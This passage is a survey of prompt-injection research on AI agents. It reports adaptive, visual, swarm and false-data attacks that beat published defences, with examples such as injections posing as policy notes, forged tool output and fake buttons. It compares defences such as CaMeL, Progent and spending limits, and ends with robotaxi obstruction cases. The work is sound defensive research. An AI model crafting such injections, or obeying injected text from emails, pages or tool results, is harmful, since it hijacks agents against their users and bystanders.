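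Their own attacks all repeated a loop of proposing injections, trying them, scoring the results and using the best to propose new ones. They ran this loop in four ways. Gradient attacks calculate which changes to the text would help most, but the group found them unreliable for language models. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes the injections and is rewarded during training for those that work. In the search attack, a language model keeps rewriting the most promising attempts. In the fourth, more than 500 people attacked the systems by hand in an online competition. For each defence, the group chose the method it thought most likely to succeed.

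| Defence | Earlier result | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | as low as 1% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks | over 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks | 96% |
| StruQ | low in its designers' tests | every case tried |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor (detectors) | varied | over 90% |
| PIGuard | varied | 71% |
| MELON | low in its designers' tests | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

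The attack on Data Sentinel, another defence against injection, made the model do the attacker's task about as accurately as it would have without the defence. The two jailbreak defences failed in 96% to 100% of cases.

Many of the successful injections looked like routine office procedure. One beat prompt sandwiching by presenting the attacker's actions as a check that the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Sandwiching repeats the user's request, which doesn't help when the agent is still trying to fulfil it. Another injection got past the Protect AI detector by posing as a note about company policy, which supposedly required deleting a certain file after every calendar change. A detector strict enough to flag such a note would also flag much ordinary correspondence. MELON failed against an injection that told any system merely summarising the text to ignore it,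 so the suspicious tool call never appeared in the second run.

The attackers could try repeatedly on each task, so a 96% success rate does not mean that 96% of hostile emails work. Against the detectors, they also saw the confidence score after each attempt. The group deliberately gave them a large computing budget because it wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how little computing that would take. On a selected set of cases, the humans succeeded every time and the search program 69% of the time, but there were hundreds of people working in parallel and only one program.

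An attacker can do a lot without any search. In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks by hand so that each instruction blended into a plausible workflow and took effect several steps later. They kept the attacker's goal and the location of the injection the same. The attacks' success rate rose from 6.2% to 20.8% against Meta SecAlign and from 14.6% to 33.3% against PIGuard. Both defences had apparently learned in part what injections usually look like, which is less useful than learning which instructions serve the user. Yang and colleagues propose alternating attack and training, so that each round of training uses injections that still beat the current model. In their own tests, this cut the success rate from 36.4% to 4.2%.

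The result also depends heavily on the attacker. He et al. attacked a small model given Meta SecAlign's training and succeeded on only 12.5% of 40 tasks, compared with 96% for Nasr et al. But their search program ran on a model with 4 billion parameters, and it hijacked the same small model on only 17.5% of tasks even with no defence.

### Pop-ups on a screenshot

Agents that work from screenshots need defences that can judge an image, and these have done no better. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, built 360 test pages that imitate ten real websites. Each page shows a pop-up with an ordinary message, such as a notice that the session has expired and the user should sign in again. The button leads to a fake sign-in page, a request for permissions or a harmful download, but the address appears only in the page's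 code, so a defence that examines the screenshot has nothing suspicious to find.

The attacker knew how each defence worked and could revise the pop-up as many as ten times in response to the defence's output. The attacks succeeded an average of 91.87% of the time across 10 set-ups with agents that see only screenshots, and 91.99% across 11 set-ups with agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields.

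Some of these tests set a fairly low bar for a successful attack. Typing anything into the false sign-in page counted, as did the single click that started a download. The website behind the pop-up was only a picture, so the agent may have had little to do except deal with the pop-up. Still, people click on such messages too, and a page's appearance doesn't reliably show where its buttons lead, so a defence would have to check the destination before the agent clicks.

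### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If every attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, an attacker with *k* attempts succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures to compare with this formula. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers hijacked Anthropic's model in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Rival models reached rates as high as 92%.

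| Attempts | Reported | If all attempts were independent | If 37% of cases never gave way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.1% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

If every attempt had the average 4.7% chance of success, attackers would have succeeded in almost every case by the hundredth attempt. The last column shows the results expected if each attempt succeeded 7.5% of the time in 63% of the cases and never in the rest. These results are very close to the reported figures, so some tasks are probably quite easy to hijack and others very hard.

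That doesn't make the hard cases safe. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, which reports its tests, Gray Swan used attacks from an earlier competition, selected because they worked on several models. A hundred such attempts may repeat the same few ideas, so a case that resists them all could still fail against a new attack.

The card describes two versions of the Gray Swan test, one with only indirect injections and one that adds jailbreaks and injections typed by the user. The three percentages may therefore cover more than indirect injection. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) attributes them to a different test, in which Gray Swan's adaptive attack program Shade targeted programming agents. The card reports much lower success rates for Shade. When the model reasoned at length before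 acting and had no extra safeguards, Shade's success rate was 0.3% at one attempt and 10.0% at 200. Without the long reasoning, the rates were 0.7% and 17.5%. Against the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Shade succeeded in 70.0% of cases after 200 attempts, even with long reasoning.

The figures for many attempts matter even if no user receives more than one hostile email, because an attacker can subscribe to the same agent, rehearse against it in private, and send only the text that worked. The victim's mail provider then sees a single message and has no failed attempts to detect. Zhang and colleagues found that some of their successful pop-ups also worked unchanged on other agents, so the attacker does not have to rehearse on the victim's product.

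### Attacks by cooperating agents

In November 2026, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single attacking model with 16 agents working in eight pairs (*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*). Each pair started with a description of one attack strategy. The agents could test an injection, read the best attempts so far and leave notes for one another. Each agent had 20 tries, for a total of 320.

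The group wrote 100 scenarios in which the attacker wants a harmless but unrelated tool call. In one, a user books a tutoring session, and the injection is meant to make the assistant record particular blood pressure and pulse readings in a health app. Because the goals are harmless, training against dangerous actions doesn't help the model resist, so the test measures whether it sticks to the user's request. The results may therefore overstate how easily an attacker could get an openly harmful action, though an attacker might build a harmful sequence from harmless steps.

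The table gives the share of scenarios in which the swarm succeeded. Google's defences outside the model were switched off.

| Model under attack | Swarm of Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 tries | Swarm of Gemini 4 Argon, 150 tries | Swarm of Gemini 4 Argon, up to 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 93% | 95% | 99% |
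| GLM-5.3 | 93% | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 97% | 99% | 99% |

Attacks succeeded almost everywhere against the three models at the bottom, which are open-weight (anyone can download and run them). Gemini 4 Argon seemed invulnerable until it faced an equally capable attacker. As an attacker, Argon was better at making the unwanted tool call look necessary for the user's task.

The swarm improved further when it could learn from one scenario to the next. When it started with no strategies and recorded each one that worked, Argon's success against Gemini 3.8 Flash within 150 tries rose from 66% to 95%. The group ran this variant only against Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the 34% for Argon itself may be too low. On the other hand, the agents received partial credit for choosing the right tool with the wrong details, which is more guidance than a real target would give. The swarm was the same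 size in all of these tests, so they don't show how much cooperation contributed.

### More training attacks, weaker defence

Developers use attack programs of this kind to generate training examples, assuming that a program that breaks more tasks yields a better defence. He et al. tested this assumption with two published programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 69% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and collected 4,282. They then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection, and attacked both copies in three new ways.

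At worst, attackers hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 47.5% of tests and the other in 27.5%. The tests were hard because, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, the group had picked 40 tasks on which simple attacks already worked against the unprotected model. The two percentages correspond to 19 and 11 tasks, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The group repeated the comparison with a second model and a second training method. The larger collection again gave the weaker defence in two of the three additional comparisons, but by only one or two tasks. These numbers alone show that extra attacks didn't reliably help, but they are weak evidence of harm.

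The explanation is more convincing than the score. Once an attack program finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it earns the same reward for repeating that trick as for finding a new one. Both programs include a penalty for repetition, but it compares wording, and the RL-Hammer paper had already reported that its program avoided the penalty by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Training on thousands of examples may therefore teach the model to resist only a few tricks.

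*AutoPI* (2026) offers separate evidence that an adaptive attacker can leave an effective technique largely untested. With 150 attempts, an adaptive attacker hijacked Gemini 3.8 Flash in 40% of the paper's scenarios. When the attacker was restricted to one technique, imitating the start of a new conversation turn, it succeeded in 64%. The unrestricted attacker could also have used that technique, but evidently did not explore it thoroughly.

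PIPETTE, He and colleagues' own system, sorts working injections by technique and gives the attack program an extra reward for one whose technique isn't already on the list. It then trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the latest data contains an instruction and whether the action serves the user's request. To keep the agent from giving up, the training also scores individual words in its output. A word is rewarded if the agent would be more likely to produce it when explicitly told to ignore the injection than when told to obey it.

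With this training, the fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against Qwen3-4B in 0.5% of tests, and the agent completed 57.9% of the user's tasks under attack, more than with any defence in the earlier table. Ordinary training on attacks had done more harm to performance, in one case cutting the share of normal tasks that the Llama model completed from 40% to 15%. Searches of about 250 attempts on the 40 hard tasks had a 10% success rate against the most vulnerable of three other models, down from 92.5% when that model had only its built-in instruction hierarchy. But a 4-billion-parameter model ran the searches, and the experience with Gemini 4 Argon suggests that a stronger attacker would do better.

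### How well the models of 2026 resist

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from a newer Gray Swan test of indirect injection. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and in 2.0% within 15 attempts. The 15-attempt rate was 2.6% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, 5.5% for its older Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

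The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on agents that use a browser succeeded in 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 states that its tests include the company's safeguards unless it specifies otherwise, so filters around the model may have contributed to the result. In an earlier Anthropic test of its browser extension, attackers had a success rate of 1%, which was still a meaningful risk according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

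These figures can't be compared directly with the 13% and 34% for Gemini 4 Argon, because Kurakin and colleagues allowed ten to twenty times as many attempts, used harmless goals and switched off the external defences. They also tested one model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, with those defences on. In 80 AgentDojo scenarios with up to 25 tries each, a swarm running on GLM-5.3 broke through the model's full protection in six (7.5%), and an older public attack program did so in two.

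In December 2025 OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Measured progress since then has been large, but it doesn't contradict this. In one test, Gemini 3.6 Flash withstood 150 tries by an attacker in 3% of scenarios, while Gemini 4 Argon withstood the same number from the same attacker in 87%. The same study found that resistance falls as the attacker improves, and a developer who releases a stronger model also gives attackers a stronger tool. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks carried over from Gray Swan's public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models, but they then broke Argon in a third of their scenarios.

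Narisetty and colleagues point out that ordinary language has no grammar that would let a model separate commands from data as a database does, so training can lower the probability of a mistake but cannot rule it out. A low enough probability would be acceptable for many uses, as it is with credit card fraud, but the same model serves millions of people. If a hostile email works on 0.2% of agents, an attacker who sends it to 100,000 mailboxes hijacks about 200 agents, and a text already tested on that model could succeed far more often.

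## From 2023: limiting what a deceived agent can do

Some designers assume that an agent's model will sometimes be deceived and rely on ordinary software around the model to limit the damage. If an attack hijacks 200 out of 100,000 agents, these limits determine what the attacker gains.

Narisetty and colleagues support this approach by citing SQL injection, which programmers stopped by changing how databases receive commands, not by getting better at recognising malicious text. But limits also block useful actions, and someone has to decide in advance what an agent may do, although people use agents partly to avoid such decisions.

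### Permissions, sandboxes and network limits

Under least privilege, the agent that pays the plumber could read invoices and pay known suppliers up to a set amount, but not open bank statements or add a new payee. Progent, which Shi and others published in 2025, sets such limits for each task. A language model turns the user's request into rules about which tools the agent may call and with what values, and an ordinary program checks every call against them. Because the rules can change as the task proceeds, an attacker could also target the model that writes them.

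A sandbox restricts the programs that an agent runs. The operating system lets them open only certain folders, and a network filter lets them contact only listed servers. Each limit can prevent leaks that the other would allow. A program that can read every folder may find a password and leak it through a listed server, while one with unrestricted network access can send out everything in the folders it is allowed to open.

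A list of approved servers offers limited protection, because an attacker may have an account on one of them. The EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's assistant sent text out through an approved Teams address. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, had already warned that merely displaying an image can leak data if its web address contains private text. He advised that assistants load images and show links only from approved addresses. A sandbox also does not restrict tools that work outside it, such as a connected email account.

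### Three abilities that are dangerous together

In June 2025 Willison named the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside the "lethal trifecta". A data thief needs private data to steal, untrusted content in which to place the instruction, and outside communication to get the data out. The attacks on GitHub's MCP server and the Comet browser used all three, and removing any one would have stopped the theft.

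Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", from October 2025, is broader. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it can access private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as human approval.

An agent with only two of the properties can still cause harm. For example, one that reads strangers' messages and can post in public could spread a false accusation without access to any private data. Splitting the properties between two agents doesn't help if one passes text to the other, because the pair then has all three.

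The rule suits narrow products, but a general assistant with a mailbox breaks it because it reads strangers' messages, has access to private ones and can send replies. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by 11 researchers that openly trades generality for security, with designs that prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

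### Two models and a controller

In 2023, Willison proposed keeping a general assistant but splitting it into two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never receives text from outside. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email, and the controller stores it under a name such as VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model, stores the answer as VAR2 and reports to the privileged model only that the summary is ready. The privileged model then tells the controller to display VAR2. An instruction in the email can corrupt the summary, but it never reaches the model that controls the tools.

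Willison's one exception lets the privileged model receive an answer that the controller can check, such as one category from a fixed list. An attacker might change which category the quarantined model picks, but can't pass their own text to the privileged model.

Willison himself called the design "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and one mistake in the controller can let hostile text through. An attacker can also use the displayed summary to trick the user, for instance into copying private data onto the attacker's website.

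### One request through CaMeL

The two-model design protects the choice of actions, but not the values used in them. Debenedetti and others published CaMeL in 2025 to close this gap. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains it with an example from their paper. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes.

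Before the assistant opens the notes, the privileged model turns the user's words into a short program, written in a restricted version of the Python programming language. Its steps are:

1. Find the notes of the latest meeting.
2. Have the quarantined model extract Bob's address from the notes.
3. Have the quarantined model extract the document's name.
4. Fetch the document with that name.
5. Send the document to the address.

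An interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out these five steps. Suppose an attacker has added a paragraph to the notes telling the assistant to forward the whole mailbox. The quarantined model may follow that instruction, but it has no tools, its answer in step 2 must have the form of an email address, and nothing in the notes can add another step.

The attacker can still replace Bob's address with their own, and in the two-model design the document would then go to the attacker. CaMeL's interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. The address came from notes that an outsider might have altered, so its tag marks it as untrusted. Before step 5, the interpreter applies the policy for sending email. It sends the document if the user already trusts the address, and otherwise asks the user.

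A subtler attack changes the document's name, perhaps to that of a salary list. A policy that checks only the address would let Bob receive the list. A stricter policy would also check whether Bob may read that file.

### Following information through a program

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, a method from the 1970s that labels data and carries the labels through every calculation. Let *S*(*v*) be the set of sources of a value *v*, and *R*(*v*) the set of people who may read it. If a program computes *v* from *a* and *b*, then

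*S*(*v*) = *S*(*a*) ∪ *S*(*b*)

*R*(*v*) = *R*(*a*) ∩ *R*(*b*)

When the interpreter combines two values, the result keeps the sources of both, and only people who may read both inputs may read it. Suppose Anna may read a salary list, and Anna and Bob may both read a meeting summary. Only Anna may read a report that combines the two, so the interpreter would stop a call that sends it to Bob, without needing to recognise an attack.

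A program's choice of action can also leak information. Suppose a program proposes lunch at noon if a private file mentions a merger and at one o'clock if it doesn't. Neither message contains anything private, but a recipient who knows the rule can tell whether the file mentions one. A strict system labels everything that depends on the condition as private, which prevents the leak but also blocks many harmless messages. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's designers demonstrated two working leaks of this general kind against their own system. In one, an attacker triggers an error, and whether the program stops reveals something about the private data.

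Some later designs let a little information back to the planning model, because a plan made before the agent reads anything cannot use what the agent learns during the task (*Twin Agent*, 2026). FIDES (Costa et al., 2025) passes on a restricted version of the untrusted content. An attacker can do less with a narrower version. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit and a choice from 16 options carries four bits, but neither can describe an unexpected problem with an invoice.

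### Security and lost usefulness

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on the AgentDojo benchmark with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Attacks of the kind CaMeL is meant to stop never succeeded. CaMeL processed about 2.8 times as much input text as the undefended agent and produced 2.7 times as much output.

Those attacks were fixed in advance, as were those in early tests of the trained defences that later failed. In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues therefore tested Progent with an attack on the model that writes its rules. Their injected text described the attacker's action as a harmless step the user had already authorised, so that the model would permit it. They ran the experiment three times on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, using eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings.

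Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 25.8% of tests. Progent reduced this to 4.2% against the standard attack and 2.6% against the adaptive one. The adaptive attack may have succeeded less often because its gentler wording also made the agent less likely to obey. But Progent also reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to about 26%, and the defended agent made around 15 times as many calls to a language model.

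Progent's designers had already published their own adaptive tests, using GPT-4o, in which 0.5% to 4.2% of attacks succeeded. The two sets of results agree, but neither study tested an attacker with full access to the model's parameters. Narisetty and colleagues work for a company that builds such defences, and they describe their results as preliminary and not peer-reviewed.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested four such systems. Their attacker didn't know which defence was running and learned only how often each injection worked. A language model used this feedback to rewrite the injection over six rounds. Combining the results for three AgentDojo settings (57 user tasks and 389 attacks) gives these figures for an agent running on DeepSeek V4 Flash:

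| Defence | User's tasks completed without attack | Adaptive attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 16.5% |
| PIGuard (a text detector) | 45.6% | 10.5% |
| Progent | 78.9% | 4.6% |
| DRIFT (plans the task, then checks departures) | 59.6% | 2.8% |
| ROPE (checks where sensitive values came from) | 73.7% | 1.5% |
| CaMeL | 38.6% | 0.5% |

CaMeL was the most secure, but the agent completed less than half as many tasks with it as without it. The seven-point loss in the original paper is therefore a poor guide to the loss with other models. CaMeL isn't designed to stop attacks that only change the agent's text, which may explain the two attacks that succeeded. Several of the researchers also designed ROPE, so its good result needs independent confirmation.

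Against the undefended agent, the new injections succeeded less often than AgentDojo's fixed injection, which worked in 22.6% of tests. This was partly because Ma and colleagues required each new injection to differ from the ones it was based on. Even so, the new injections got past PIGuard, which had blocked all the fixed ones. One was a false bill that listed new payment details without any sentence that read like an order, and the agent paid the attacker.

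Ma and colleagues also found that attacks worked best when the user asked the agent to take whatever actions a document specified, as in "do everything on my to-do list". On GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard let through 54.2% of attacks on such tasks, compared with 17.3% when the user spelled everything out. Progent and DRIFT let through at most 11% in both cases. For many of the open-ended requests, they allowed the agent only to read, which stops the attack but may also prevent the agent from doing what the user asked.

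### Tasks that need a changing plan

Many ordinary tasks have steps that aren't known at the start. A shopping site may require the agent to log in before paying, then email a security code. The user never mentioned a code, so an agent with a fixed plan has no permission to look for it. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan.

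They built a benchmark of 60 tasks in shopping, GitHub projects and daily life, all of which do. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo, and each includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a request to log in. These are the results with GPT-4o, except for Meta SecAlign, which is a separately trained version of Llama:

| Defence | User's tasks completed without attack | Attack success rate |
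|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Meta SecAlign | 55.0% | 9.0% |

CaMeL scored the same as an agent that does nothing would. Li and colleagues attribute CaMeL's failure to its fixed program, and Progent's to the difficulty of choosing the right permissions from a large set of tools. But the test put both at a disadvantage. CaMeL needs policies written for each setting, which is why Ma and colleagues left it out of their own tests on this benchmark. Li and colleagues also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, so the user could not approve unforeseen steps.

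Meta SecAlign looks best in this table because it leaves the agent free to act, but the attacks did not adapt to the defence. In Nasr and colleagues' earlier tests, adaptive attackers defeated it in 96% of cases. Ma and colleagues report that on the same benchmark, ROPE let GPT-4o-mini complete 43.3% of tasks, compared with 46.7% without a defence, while only 2.9% of adaptive attacks succeeded. ROPE blocks a call only when a sensitive value, such as a payee's account number, comes from untrusted content, and it doesn't fix the agent's plan in advance. This suggests designers can recover some usefulness by controlling values instead of the agent's steps.

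This approach doesn't help when the task requires using an untrusted value. For example, someone who asks an agent to pay the bill in a file wants it to use the account number in that file. Narisetty and colleagues consider such tasks the deepest open problem for the approach. The usual solution is to ask the user to approve the value, but the user may do so without checking it.

### False data without an instruction

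An attacker can misdirect an agent without giving it any instruction. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (July 2026), Choi, Kim and colleagues described attacks in which the model mistakes the attacker's text for information from a trusted tool. The agent still carries out the user's task, but with false data.

An email tool might return each message as a sender, a subject and a body, separated by punctuation marks. The agent has reason to trust the sender's address because the mail service supplies it. An attacker can write an email whose body imitates this format, so that the model reads part of the body as a second email from the user's colleague Alice. The imitation doesn't need the exact punctuation an ordinary program would require, because a language model only needs it to look similar. GPT-5.2 accepted false entries in 38.8% of tests even when dollar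 signs replaced the quotation marks.

Choi and colleagues used the same idea on Anthropic's Claude in Chrome and two other web agents. These agents number the buttons on a page and click by number. A product review contained text that looked like a "Read more" button, labelled with the number of the real "Buy now" button. When a user asked for a summary of the reviews, the agent tried to read more and bought the product. Claude in Chrome did ask for permission to click, but without saying what it would click.

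Programming agents made similar mistakes. A comment forged to look like it came from a project's maintainer led Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI to run an attacker's command. In another attack, the description of a proposed code change contained a made-up record of the agent inspecting harmless code. The agent concluded that it had already done the review, so it accepted the malicious code. All three agents asked the user for approval first, but the explanation they showed was based on the same false record.

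The group then added 108 such attacks to AgentDojo and ran them on GPT-5.2. Ordinary injected instructions succeeded in 0.2% of tests with no added defence, so the model's training worked well against those. False data was far more effective:

| Defence | Success rate of false data | User's tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random codes added to field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
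| Progent | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strict tracking | 0% | 36.5% |

A detector that looked for hostile instructions missed all 108 attacks. CaMeL with its normal tracking still let through 23.1%, because a programming error removed the tags from values that the quarantined model had extracted. Choi and colleagues reported the error to CaMeL's designers. Without any source tracking, CaMeL let through 25.0%, so separating the two models stopped many attacks but was far from enough.

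Random codes need the fewest resources of these defences. The tool adds an unpredictable string to each field name or button number, and the attacker can't imitate the string because it doesn't exist until the agent runs. OpenAI's browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, already numbered its buttons this way, and the button attack failed against it. The codes don't protect totals, though. If the attacker adds a false payment to a list and the user asks for the sum, the model may include that payment even though it lacks a code.

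### Wrong labels and wrong policies

Strict tracking gives good protection only if the labels and policies are right. If a user pastes a stranger's text into a request, it looks like the user's own words. The deployed version of FIDES treats data with no label as trusted, according to Narisetty and colleagues, so a single forgotten label can cause untrusted data to be treated as trusted. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted by default would be safer but would cause more interruptions.

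Even a correct label may not describe the danger. Chang and colleagues give the example of a company that trusts all internal email, which helps an attacker who is an employee or has taken over an employee's account. A rule stored in memory from an untrusted document may also have lost its label by the time the agent retrieves it. The agent permission system in *AgentCap* (2026) does not yet track sources through long-term memory, which the paper lists as future work.

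Policies are harder still, because somebody has to write one for every tool and keep it up to date. CaMeL's designers acknowledge this burden. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, doubts that ordinary users can manage it and hopes for well-chosen defaults. Language models can draft policies, as in Progent, but Choi and colleagues know of no practical method that makes them both accurate and detailed enough. A company with a few fixed processes could have staff write the policies once, so these designs are more realistic for a task like paying invoices than for a personal assistant.

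### What products use and official bodies recommend

The commercial agents in Choi and colleagues' study relied mainly on permission requests, along with training against injected instructions. Some products add other limits, such as Claude Code's option to run commands in a sandbox and GitHub's optional mode that hides outsiders' text from agents. These measures are easier to add than CaMeL, which requires developers to rebuild the agent, because they leave the agent's basic loop unchanged. Progent can also run as a separate layer in front of an existing agent's tools.

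Official advice has moved towards limiting damage. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never be able to fix prompt injection as completely as they fixed SQL injection. It recommends safeguards outside the model and advises against giving privileged tools to a model that processes email from outsiders.

In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance, released its 2026 list of the ten main risks for agents, which ranks the hijacking of an agent's goal first. The list extends least privilege to "least agency", meaning that an agent should have no more freedom to act than its task requires. In its guidance on language models, OWASP also notes that an attacker can inject instructions into a model that screens for injections, so the screening model is not an independent barrier.

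NIST was at an earlier stage. In its January 2026 request for information, it asked developers what protections they used and how well these worked, but set no requirements. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) finds that recent guidance on governing agents consistently recommends least privilege, controls on high-risk actions and records that investigators can trace. Neither the request nor the guidance covers how much usefulness a developer should give up, which is the hardest decision in the tests above.

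### Protecting people outside the arrangement

A supplier, customer or stranger who never chose to use an agent can still lose money or data if it is hijacked. Source labels give them some protection, but a hard limit on the agent's actions works even when the labels are wrong.

A spending limit is the simplest example. If each of the 200 hijacked agents can spend at most $50 a day without further approval, the attacker can take no more than $10,000 a day. Payment providers need a separate limit on what one new recipient can collect from many agents, since each payment would look normal to the agent that made it. A daily cap on messages to new contacts similarly limits what each hijacked agent can do, and it slows attacks that spread between assistants.

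*AgentCap* sets such limits for each request. The agent receives permissions for one task with a fixed budget, and the system can withdraw them while the task runs. In tests with GPT-5.4, no attack from two benchmarks succeeded, but this doesn't show how well *AgentCap* would withstand an attacker who knows the budget and stays within it.

Developers can also make actions easier to undo. An agent can save an email as a draft, move a file to a recycle bin instead of deleting it, or propose a code change on a separate copy of the project. A bank could hold a payment to a new recipient for a day. The delay helps only if someone has a reason to check the payment during that time, so the user should receive a notice through a channel the agent can't alter.

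Logs let an investigator find out what happened and who else was harmed. A hijacked agent pays with the user's valid credentials, so a record of the payment alone is not enough. The log also needs the text the agent read, the source of each value in the call and the rule that allowed it. The software around the agent should write the log where the agent can't delete entries. The log holds private messages, so it needs its own access limits.

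In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, a planner drafts actions, a policy gate approves or rejects them, only a privileged executor can carry them out, and an independent auditor reviews the log on a schedule. This separation fails if agents can pass approvals to one another, since an attacker who controls one agent may then get approval from the others. An instant payment may also be gone before the auditor's next review, so a low spending limit or a delay helps a victim more than a complete record of the theft.

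## From 2023: attacks on riders, supervisors and bystanders

Robotaxis stop when someone stands in their way, and many software agents ask a person's permission before a risky action. Both precautions protect people from the systems' mistakes, but attackers can exploit them. Anyone can trap a robotaxi's passengers by blocking the car, and an attacker who has deceived an agent can use it to mislead the person who checks its work.

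### Stopping a robotaxi

A robotaxi's planning software looks for a path that keeps a safe distance from people and obstacles. If it finds none, the car stops safely and waits. Cuthbertson explains in *Man accused of ‘trapping’ Waymos and pelting them with eggs* that the software treats a traffic cone as a construction hazard that the car cannot pass. A cone on the bonnet stays in front of the car whichever way the wheels turn, so the software finds no safe path. A person close to the car has the same effect until they walk away.

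The car can contact the company's remote staff for help. At Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, these workers can look through the car's cameras and suggest a path, but the car's software still drives. They can't lift a cone off the bonnet, so the car may be stuck until someone on the street removes it.

In July 2023 the San Francisco activist group Safe Street Rebel disabled robotaxis with traffic cones to protest the expansion of Waymo and its rival Cruise. The group posted a TikTok video showing how to do it, according to Taylor (2023), in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*. California's regulator approved the expansion the following month.

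Soon after Waymo launched its service in Denver in September 2026, a man there began stopping his Toyota in front of its robotaxis, placing cones around them and throwing eggs at them. Waymo counted about 30 such incidents and reported seven to the police. At least one car had a rider, Jeff Hunley, who said he was "more shocked than scared" and doubted that the man had noticed him, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*. The Toyota belonged to a company that leases cars to drivers for Lyft, a competing taxi service, which suggests a motive but doesn't prove one.

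Blocking a robotaxi with a cone scores 0 or 1 on the car industry's scale for rating attacks, where a lower total means an easier attack. It takes a few minutes and no expertise, and robotaxis drive past on public streets.

Stopped cars also affect everyone behind them. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Waymo cars blocked important streets in San Francisco after the fireworks on 4 July 2026, and that the mayor asked the state for rules on how robotaxis should operate during major events. No attack caused this blockage or a similar one in December 2025, when traffic lights failed during a power cut. Waymo later explained that many cars had sent remote staff requests to confirm what to do at junctions where the lights were out, and that the backlog delayed the answers.

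An attacker could create such a backlog deliberately. Suppose 20 workers each need two minutes per request, so they can handle 600 an hour. If obstructions produce 1,200 requests in an hour, 600 are still waiting when the hour ends, and clearing them takes another hour even if no more arrive. A company therefore needs to plan its remote staffing for many simultaneous stops, not just the average number.

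### Riders trapped inside

In January 2026 a man in San Francisco attacked a Waymo carrying Doug Fulop and two other passengers. He punched the windows, tried to lift the car and shouted that he wanted to kill them for giving money to a robot. Griffith reports in *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* that the riders called the police and Waymo. Waymo's staff stayed on the phone but said they would not direct the car away while someone was standing nearby. After about six minutes, cheering bystanders distracted the man, he moved away, and the car drove off. A police report supported Fulop's account.

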